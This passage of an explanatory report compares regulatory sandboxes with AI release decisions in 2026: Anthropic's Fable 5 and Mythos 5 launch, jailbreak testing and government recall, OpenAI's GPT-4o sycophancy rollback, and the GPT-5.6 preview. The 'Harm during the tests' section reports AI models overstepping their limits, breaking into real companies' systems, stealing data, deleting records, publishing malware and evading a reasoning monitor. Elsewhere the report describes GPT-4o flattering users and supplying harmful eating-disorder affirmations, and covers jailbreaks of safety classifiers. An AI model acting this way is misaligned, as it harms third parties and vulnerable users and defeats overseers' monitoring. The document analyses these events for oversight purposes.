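Neither scheme ends with permission to sell. Phase three is still part of Utah's sandbox, and when the agreement expires, the old rules apply again unless the state changes them. The slides for the medical board list several possible permanent arrangements. One would treat an AI system somewhat like a new doctor: the federal regulator would evaluate its training, and it would then complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring. In the EU, the next step is the conformity assessment, which providers of some high-risk systems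 carry out themselves. For those systems, the sandbox may be the only time an outsider tests the product before release, so if the exit report contained no measurements, the main evidence would be the provider's own claims.

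## Claude Mythos and Fable: restricted release, general release, recall and return

Utah's regulators decide when Doctronic's AI may issue a prescription before a doctor has seen it. Anthropic made a comparable decision itself when it opened its most capable AI model to the public in June 2026. Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model, which stayed offline for 19 days.

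### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. This ability helps both defenders repairing flaws and attackers trying to break in, so Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that run or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and mentions over 40 further organisations.

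By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements first. Anthropic wanted to offer the same abilities to everyone eventually, but that would take safeguards it said neither it nor any other developer that it knew of had yet developed.

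Glasswing resembled a sandbox, and its partners could show how useful the model was to defenders. But Anthropic could learn very little from them about misuse, which it most needed to understand, because it had picked organisations with strong reasons to behave well.

The programme was also meant to give defenders a head start. The share of discovered flaws that software makers had fixed would have been a natural exit criterion for that goal. Anthropic wrote that checking and patching had become the bottleneck, but its condition for general release covered only its own safeguards.

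### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners, and a programme for selected biology researchers was to follow.

Fable 5 depends on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage check for cyberattacks. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block them. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and work on building frontier AI models.

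In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up the same handover. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Many of those sessions were harmless, as Anthropic knew they would be. It set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless but had some small chance of being dangerous, and called this a safety margin. When dangerous requests are rare, even a good classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests about computer security are dangerous. A lenient classifier might stop 8 of the 10 and block 50 harmless requests. A strict one might stop all 10 but block 1,000 harmless requests, or 100 for each dangerous one.

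The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that only slightly shifts what the classifier allows will mostly let through requests that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. A "universal" jailbreak, which enables a whole class of harmful behaviour, is much more serious.

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The commentator thezvi defended this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that a user's realistic alternative to Fable 5 was using Opus 4.8 all the time, not Mythos 5. This argument is good for most users but weaker for biologists, because Fable 5 at first handed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 anyway.

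### What Anthropic had written down in advance

Anthropic set thresholds before the release in its Responsible Scaling Policy and in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet its legal duties. The system card reports how Mythos 5 compared with those thresholds.

| Risk | Written threshold | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Upper tier: the model runs whole operations alone and develops new methods of attack | Lower tier |
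| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Treated as crossed |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace the scarce experts such work requires | Not crossed, but "a much less clear" judgement than before |

A model that crossed the second threshold needed protections such as classifiers, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. Mythos 5 stayed in the lower tier for cyberattacks, but Anthropic wrote that it had "chosen" to add the extra cyber safeguards. Anthropic also added broad biology classifiers without finding that the model had crossed the third threshold. The safeguards that most distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5 therefore went beyond what the written thresholds required.

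Anthropic was sensible to do more than the thresholds called for, but that also means the thresholds were poor guides to the decision. The company had withheld Mythos Preview from the public for two months because of its cyber abilities, and its successor still fell in the lower of two tiers.

Anthropic's condition for the release, set in April, was that new safeguards must be strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. At launch, the company restated this condition and said the safeguards now met it. It had published neither a figure for "reliably" nor a maximum rate of false alarms. The closest thing to a pass mark was in the system card, where Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It published that standard on the same day as the results.

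Whether Fable 5 met the criterion depends on what counts as a successful attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long one reliably. The safeguards therefore failed on the first day if any jailbreak counts, but had not yet failed if only a universal jailbreak does. Anthropic released the model before the institute had finished testing.

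In its launch announcement, Anthropic also cited more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks that produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, this figure comes from a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A private competition on Fable 5 produced no successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions, but participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

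Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of short attack tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. This is stronger evidence because it compares the two models on the same tasks, under conditions closer to those a real attacker would have. It supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than its earlier models, but it cannot show that the remaining risk was acceptable, since a successful attack on Fable 5 could also give the attacker a more capable model.

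Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after stating that adequate safeguards did not yet exist. Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its guardrails. The wording of the June statement suggests a further explanation. Anthropic had written that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5 launched with safeguards that Anthropic considered strong but admitted were not yet precise.

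Outside testers supplied evidence, but Anthropic decided when it had enough.

### The recall of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that applied export controls to both models. Such controls usually restrict sending technology abroad. This one barred all foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

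In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed a way to check nationality. A developer with such a check might have been able to keep serving its American customers in June.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but the government had so far given the company only verbal evidence of it.

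Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a launch partner in Glasswing, found the jailbreak. It made Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5.

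If those results are right, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But the results don't show how much more the same method could have extracted. To find out, a tester would have to use the method on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic did not describe such a test, though it spent about two weeks reviewing the report.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

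There is, however, a reasonable case for acting first. The model had been public for three days, and ten days earlier its developer had written that the necessary safeguards did not exist. An attack on a hospital or power company may be irreversible, unlike a short suspension. But these reasons would justify a brief, explained suspension of the risky functions rather than an order based on nationality, which addressed the concern poorly because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

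Anthropic is also not an impartial source on the government's reasons, because it was contesting the order. If the government had explained its concern in a letter, outsiders could have judged whether the response was proportionate, and Anthropic would have known what to fix.

### The terms of return

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the main question is who uses the model, because Anthropic had vetted the organisations using Mythos 5 and knew where they were based.

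Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, customers lost some useful help and gained very little safety.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment supports the decision to let Fable 5 return, but it makes the recall harder to understand, because the old safeguards were in place when the government ordered it.

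Anthropic also made commitments about future models, building on its work with the government on an executive order of 2 June. It will give government testers early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for testing. These commitments give the government better evidence before a release, but they do not specify a test result that would delay the release, so another disagreement could end in another sudden order.

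### A scale for jailbreaks

The recall showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft that Anthropic published after the return scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
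- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The combined score places a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors may raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools an attacker already has is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

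By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably stop at the same point. The principle is sound, though a reader may reasonably be suspicious of a scale that a company drafts after a recall and that would have rated the cause of the recall as harmless. Anthropic illustrates the principle with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak adds nothing today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

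The weakness is that the baseline rises as other companies release more capable models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Once that happens, most jailbreaks of Fable 5 will score zero, however much damage such models do collectively. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 in 2019 had the same problem.

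The draft also doesn't say when a model should be recalled, the decision that caused the trouble in June. Anthropic promised to start work immediately on a fix for the most severe jailbreaks, but did not name a severity level at which a company should withdraw a model or a government should order it to. A recall level would have given both sides a threshold to debate before the model went offline.

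Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised it as unusually transparent, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing. The article also criticised the channel as narrow and noted that it pays nothing, which matters because criminals will pay for a working jailbreak.

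### Looser safeguards by the autumn

Anthropic soon began to narrow the safety margin. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that on 7 August Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. If nearly all the blocked requests were harmless, a cut that large need not let through many dangerous ones.

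Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 next, on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, even though the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

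Fable 5.1 also lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months earlier, the government had taken Fable 5 offline after Amazon's researchers used a jailbreak to get it to find vulnerabilities. Much of what they obtained no longer required a jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but Anthropic still meant to block riskier work, so the code that demonstrated an exploit might remain off limits.

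Anthropic used the jailbreak scale for this release too, writing that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels, so this does not rule out that someone had found a high-severity one. A count of known jailbreaks at each level would be much more informative and need not reveal how any of them work.

Anthropic still kept the two products separate when it released version 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The public has had a version of the model with extra safeguards since June, but Anthropic has never made the version without them generally available.

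### Harm during the tests

Some of the clearest harm in this case happened during testing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which had happened in January.

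| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used a security company's stolen credentials |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |

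In each test, the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed for months. When Anthropic contacted the victims of the first three incidents, the two it could reach had not detected anything.

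Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 test from various points and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

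These findings weaken part of the evidence behind the June release. At the time, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from its models' own misaligned actions as very low, but it has since raised the rating to low. It acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The tests were of a kind it regularly runs before a release, so the Mythos 5 incident may well have happened before 9 June. If it did, the company had unread evidence of the incident in its records when it judged the model ready.

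Fable 5's customers faced less of this risk than the companies affected by the tests. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards during the tests to measure what the models could do, and it later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Financial regulators usually require the most protection during a test and relax it at the exit. Here the test was the least protected stage, so safety depended entirely on keeping the model away from real systems. The affected companies had not agreed to take part, and neither had the Gateshead residents whose power Emergent cut off to check its meters.

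Better isolation would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access. Some tests are realistic only with internet access, and someone has to watch the model during those tests.

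Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It has since added monitoring, set new requirements for outside partners, and signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents. One of the new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A check before each run that the test machine could not reach the internet would not have depended on the model's reasoning.

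## OpenAI's release decisions: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 without a government order, unlike Anthropic, which took Fable 5 offline because of one. The update had passed OpenAI's own checks, but users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In June 2026, before GPT-5.6 launched, the American government asked OpenAI to restrict the new model. About 20 approved customers used it for 13 days before the public could.

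### How a faulty update passed

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated the model every few months, each time combining many small changes to its training. The April update changed how the model learned from user feedback, among other things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published a week after the launch, describes the checks.

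| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not block the update |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation with experienced staff | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | How a small number of users react to the new version | They seemed to like it |

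None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, but had not made that research part of its release process. The uneasy testers had not named sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague complaint against good test results and launched the update.

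OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call". It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a week's delay to find out what was bothering the testers would have done very little harm, even though a developer cannot stop every launch because somebody finds the model a little odd.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company acknowledged that this version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test that Bloomberg first reported. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

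By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took only about 24 hours because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had a working older version.

### Why users' approval missed the fault

OpenAI used user ratings both to train the April update and to test it. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. In an early assessment, it concluded that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used thumbs-up ratings again in the A/B test. A model trained on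 these ratings will probably receive more thumbs-up in a test even if its answers have not improved.

User ratings can miss harm because the users most at risk may also be the most pleased. Someone who wants encouragement to stop eating, or to send a furious message to their boss, will probably give a high rating to an answer that agrees with them. MaNaDr's high patient ratings in Singapore had the same weakness.

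Even if those users had complained, the average could have hidden their complaints. Suppose 80% of rated answers get a thumbs-up, and a more flattering update raises this to 82% in ordinary conversations. In one of every 200 conversations, agreeing with the user is dangerous, and all of those users give a thumbs-down. The overall share still rises to about 81.6%, so the update looks like an improvement.

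OpenAI's first explanation was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy a compliment at first but find compliments irritating by the end of the week. A longer A/B test might have helped, but a larger one would not have helped much, since it would only have measured the same short-term approval more precisely.

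A direct test for sycophancy is also fairly easy to build. OpenAI could have given the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's, and checked whether its assessment changed. This test does not depend on anyone noticing the flattery.

### What can now block a launch

Before the withdrawal, the tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception and hallucination, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. In May 2025 it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. In some cases, it would let volunteers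 try a version before release.

The new rule gives testers' unease a formal role, but OpenAI did not say how much unease is enough to stop a launch or who can stop it. A more definite rule might delay an update for a week whenever two expert testers independently object, and require someone to investigate. Without such a rule, OpenAI could again launch an update with good metrics despite testers' vague complaints.

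OpenAI acted on some of these promises in later releases. The *GPT-5* system card, the safety document for that model, lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is a separate safety card for new versions of a model that was already in general use, and it includes tests on mental health. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. The card also labels the versions by month, so readers can tell which one the results describe, which they could not do with Upstart's published figures.

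These documents show that OpenAI tests and reports more than it did for the April update. They are weaker evidence that the rule can stop a launch, because a card for a released model describes a version that passed. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since delayed any release over a model's personality. If it has, an account of what the testers noticed and what the company changed would be the best evidence that the rule works.

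### The executive order of 2 June 2026

OpenAI alone was responsible for the checks on GPT-4o. By the time OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, the government had begun setting up its own review.

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI in May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. Manila Bulletin's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

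News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a longer sequence:

1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
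2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not limit how long a model may be available only to the partners. If that stage lasted 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, a model could reach the public 43 days after the government first received it.

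Taking part is voluntary, and the order says nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. It gave officials 60 days to work out the details. The classified threshold will determine which models the government examines, much as the FCA's entry criteria determine which firms may test. The order does not say what result would let a model leave the review, so the government could find a model dangerous and explain why, but still have no agreed way to decide when the developer had done enough.

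### OpenAI's own threshold

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate its models on abilities that could cause severe harm in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. A "High" rating requires extra safeguards, and "Critical" is the highest level. For biology, the GPT-5 system card defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI gave GPT-5 that rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could provide such help.

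OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates all three versions of the model High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for self-improvement. The most powerful version, Sol, stayed below Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack without human help.

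This is decent evidence about what the model would do under the conditions OpenAI tested. But an attacker might combine the model with other tools or try for longer, and one failed attempt doesn't show that the next will fail. OpenAI acknowledged this and cited the uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

However, in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI had therefore judged that Sol could go to everyone with safeguards, and it restricted the model to a few customers because of the government's request, not because of its own framework.

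### Thirteen days with about 20 customers

The request came from talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", but in its announcement OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

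The preview began on 26 June. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that there were roughly 20 approved customers and that OpenAI had not named any of them. Some outsiders had used the model before the preview. One of them, the head of a chatbot company, later wrote about losing access, so the start of the preview seems to have ended a test for at least some people.

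OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether they got in the way of ordinary work. Twenty trusted organisations could help show the effect on ordinary work, but they were a poor source of evidence on misuse, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners had been. The group was small even for testing ordinary work, since a fault affecting one organisation in 50 would have about a 67% chance of affecting none of the 20.

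Most of the evidence about misuse had to come from people paid to attack the model. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many situations. Outside experts attacked the model before and during the preview. The number of hours measures OpenAI's effort, but to judge the results, a reader would need to know how many jailbreaks it found, how serious they were and whether the fixes held.

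The preview was poorly suited to catching another fault like GPT-4o's. Customers used GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, and not through ChatGPT, where people ask for personal advice. The 20 security-minded companies might never have asked the model to approve of a personal decision during the two weeks. OpenAI therefore still needed its own checks on the model's personality, regardless of the government's view of the cyber risk.

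GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department approved the launch after its testing centre, CAISI, ran additional tests. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials.

If those changes made the model safer, they are the best argument for the delay. But the public accounts of the launch do not list them or give the results of CAISI's extra tests. OpenAI had announced aims for the preview, but neither the company nor the government published a criterion for ending it.

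Accounts differ on whether the government decided anything. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration approved the release. The news site AInauten reports that OpenAI said the government had no objections, while the White House said that the launch needed no formal approval and that all testing was voluntary. If the White House is right, OpenAI made the final decision, as it had with GPT-4o, although in practice it waited until officials were satisfied.

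### The security case and its critics

Officials thought GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026). OpenAI's own results support the comparison, since Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of attack skills while producing about a third as much output. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of these skills, so it was reasonable for the government to want to examine Sol before its release. A request before launch also does less damage than a recall, because nobody has built anything that depends on the model.

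OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to making such restrictions the long-term default. It argued that they keep the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems, and it wanted a repeatable process instead. The point about defenders is a good one, since a hospital's security team was less likely than a large technology company to be among the first 20 customers. A thirteen-day delay to one release does modest harm, but the harm grows if developers release several models a year and each wait is longer.

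Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that the government was choosing who got access company by company. O'Brien quotes her as saying, "No law. No process. No oversight."

She was largely right. There was an executive order, but it expressly created no power to require approval, and officials had not finished the framework it called for. The order assigned the design of that framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The two offices that made the request, and the department that reportedly approved the launch, had only advisory roles in that work.

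OpenAI could have refused the preview, but it had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business, because the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. That pressure weakens an argument the administration could make, that a voluntary arrangement needs no law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the recall of Anthropic's models an implicit threat to every later model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise describes the order as involuntary approval in practice.

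The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. It also points out that under secret rules, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, but such favouritism is hard to rule out when the customers are not named. Publishing their names and the reason for choosing each would help rule it out, without revealing anything about how to attack a computer.

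### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August 2026 and showed it to several large technology companies at the White House three days later. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that might take part would know the details.

Some details became public anyway. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports an exemption for cheaper models whose developers publish the weights. This spares small developers a review they might struggle to afford. But a developer cannot recall published weights, so a cheap open model that turned out to be dangerous would be the hardest kind to withdraw. The exemption makes sense only if cheaper models are reliably less capable.

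Semafor reported that most smaller developers and open-source companies had not seen the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the large companies that have seen it. A company that knows the tests and the timetable can plan its launch around them, while a newcomer might learn only late in development that its model needs a review.

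The White House replied that national security tests may contain classified information. An official quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* added that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because they could help attackers and a developer could train its model to do well on them. Without revealing any questions, the government could still publish who makes each decision, how long it may take, what kind of result delays a release and how a company can appeal.

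Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wants to know who is taking part and what legal authority the government has. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says new frontier models were already going through the secret review. OpenAI released its next model, Astra, while the framework was still hidden, which added to the pressure to publish it.

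The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

The White House still had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) set out what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute had found ways past some of Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released it. If the framework prevents that kind of early access, American officials will have one fewer independent set of results when they decide whether a model is ready.

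## What the cases share and where AI models differ

The table below compares the cases by decision-maker, criterion, evidence, scale and reversibility.

| Case | Who decided | Exit criterion | Main evidence | Scale | Reversible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British financial sandbox | FCA on limits, firm on launch | A "successful" test, undefined, plus licensing conditions | Firm's final report | Limits for each firm, then the open market | Licence |
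| Xinja and Volt | APRA | Readiness for the full rules | Plans, systems and capital | A$2 million in deposits, then no such cap | Licence and deposits |
| Upstart | Upstart, by asking to leave | None | Upstart's own reports | 1.3 million loans in 2021, no published cap | The letter, but not loans already made |
| MaNaDr | Health ministry, for the whole sector | Sandbox had met its objectives | No major complaints in 40,000 consultations | 11 participants, then 120,000 requests a month at one | Licence, but not missed diagnoses |
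| German health apps | BfArM, subject to the courts | Proof that patients benefit | Comparative study | No general cap on prescriptions | Listing and some payments |
| Emergent | Ofgem | Better than the existing rule | Trial with about 165 customers | Limit of 2,000, then any eligible building | Metering method |
| Doctronic | Utah's AI office | 250 prescriptions per drug group, plus approval | Physicians' agreement with the AI | 250 per group at first | Automatic renewals, but not harm to a patient |
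| EU AI sandboxes | Provider or assessment body | Requirements of the AI Act | Exit report and conformity assessment | Varies with the plan | Depends on the product |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | No fixed threshold | Misuse monitoring, partners' research | Four versions, no cap on users | Nothing |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Good overall test results | Evaluations and user ratings | Small A/B test, then 500 million weekly users | The update, in about a day |
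| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, then the US government | Safeguards that "reliably" prevent misuse | Attacks by staff and outsiders | About 200 vetted partners, then the public | Access, but not attacks already made |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after a government request | None published | Company and government tests, short preview | About 20 customers, then the public | Access, but not attacks already made |

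Only Germany requires a comparison with people who did not use the product. Most of the other decisions were based on the firm's own evidence, with no published pass mark.

### How exits went wrong

In several cases, nobody had tested an important part of the product. Xinja got its full licence before it had an established lending business, and a human adviser checked the British advice software. The GPT-5.6 preview left out ChatGPT.

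Upstart kept changing its model, and some firms in the first British cohort changed their business models before launch, so their test results were weaker evidence about the products they later sold.

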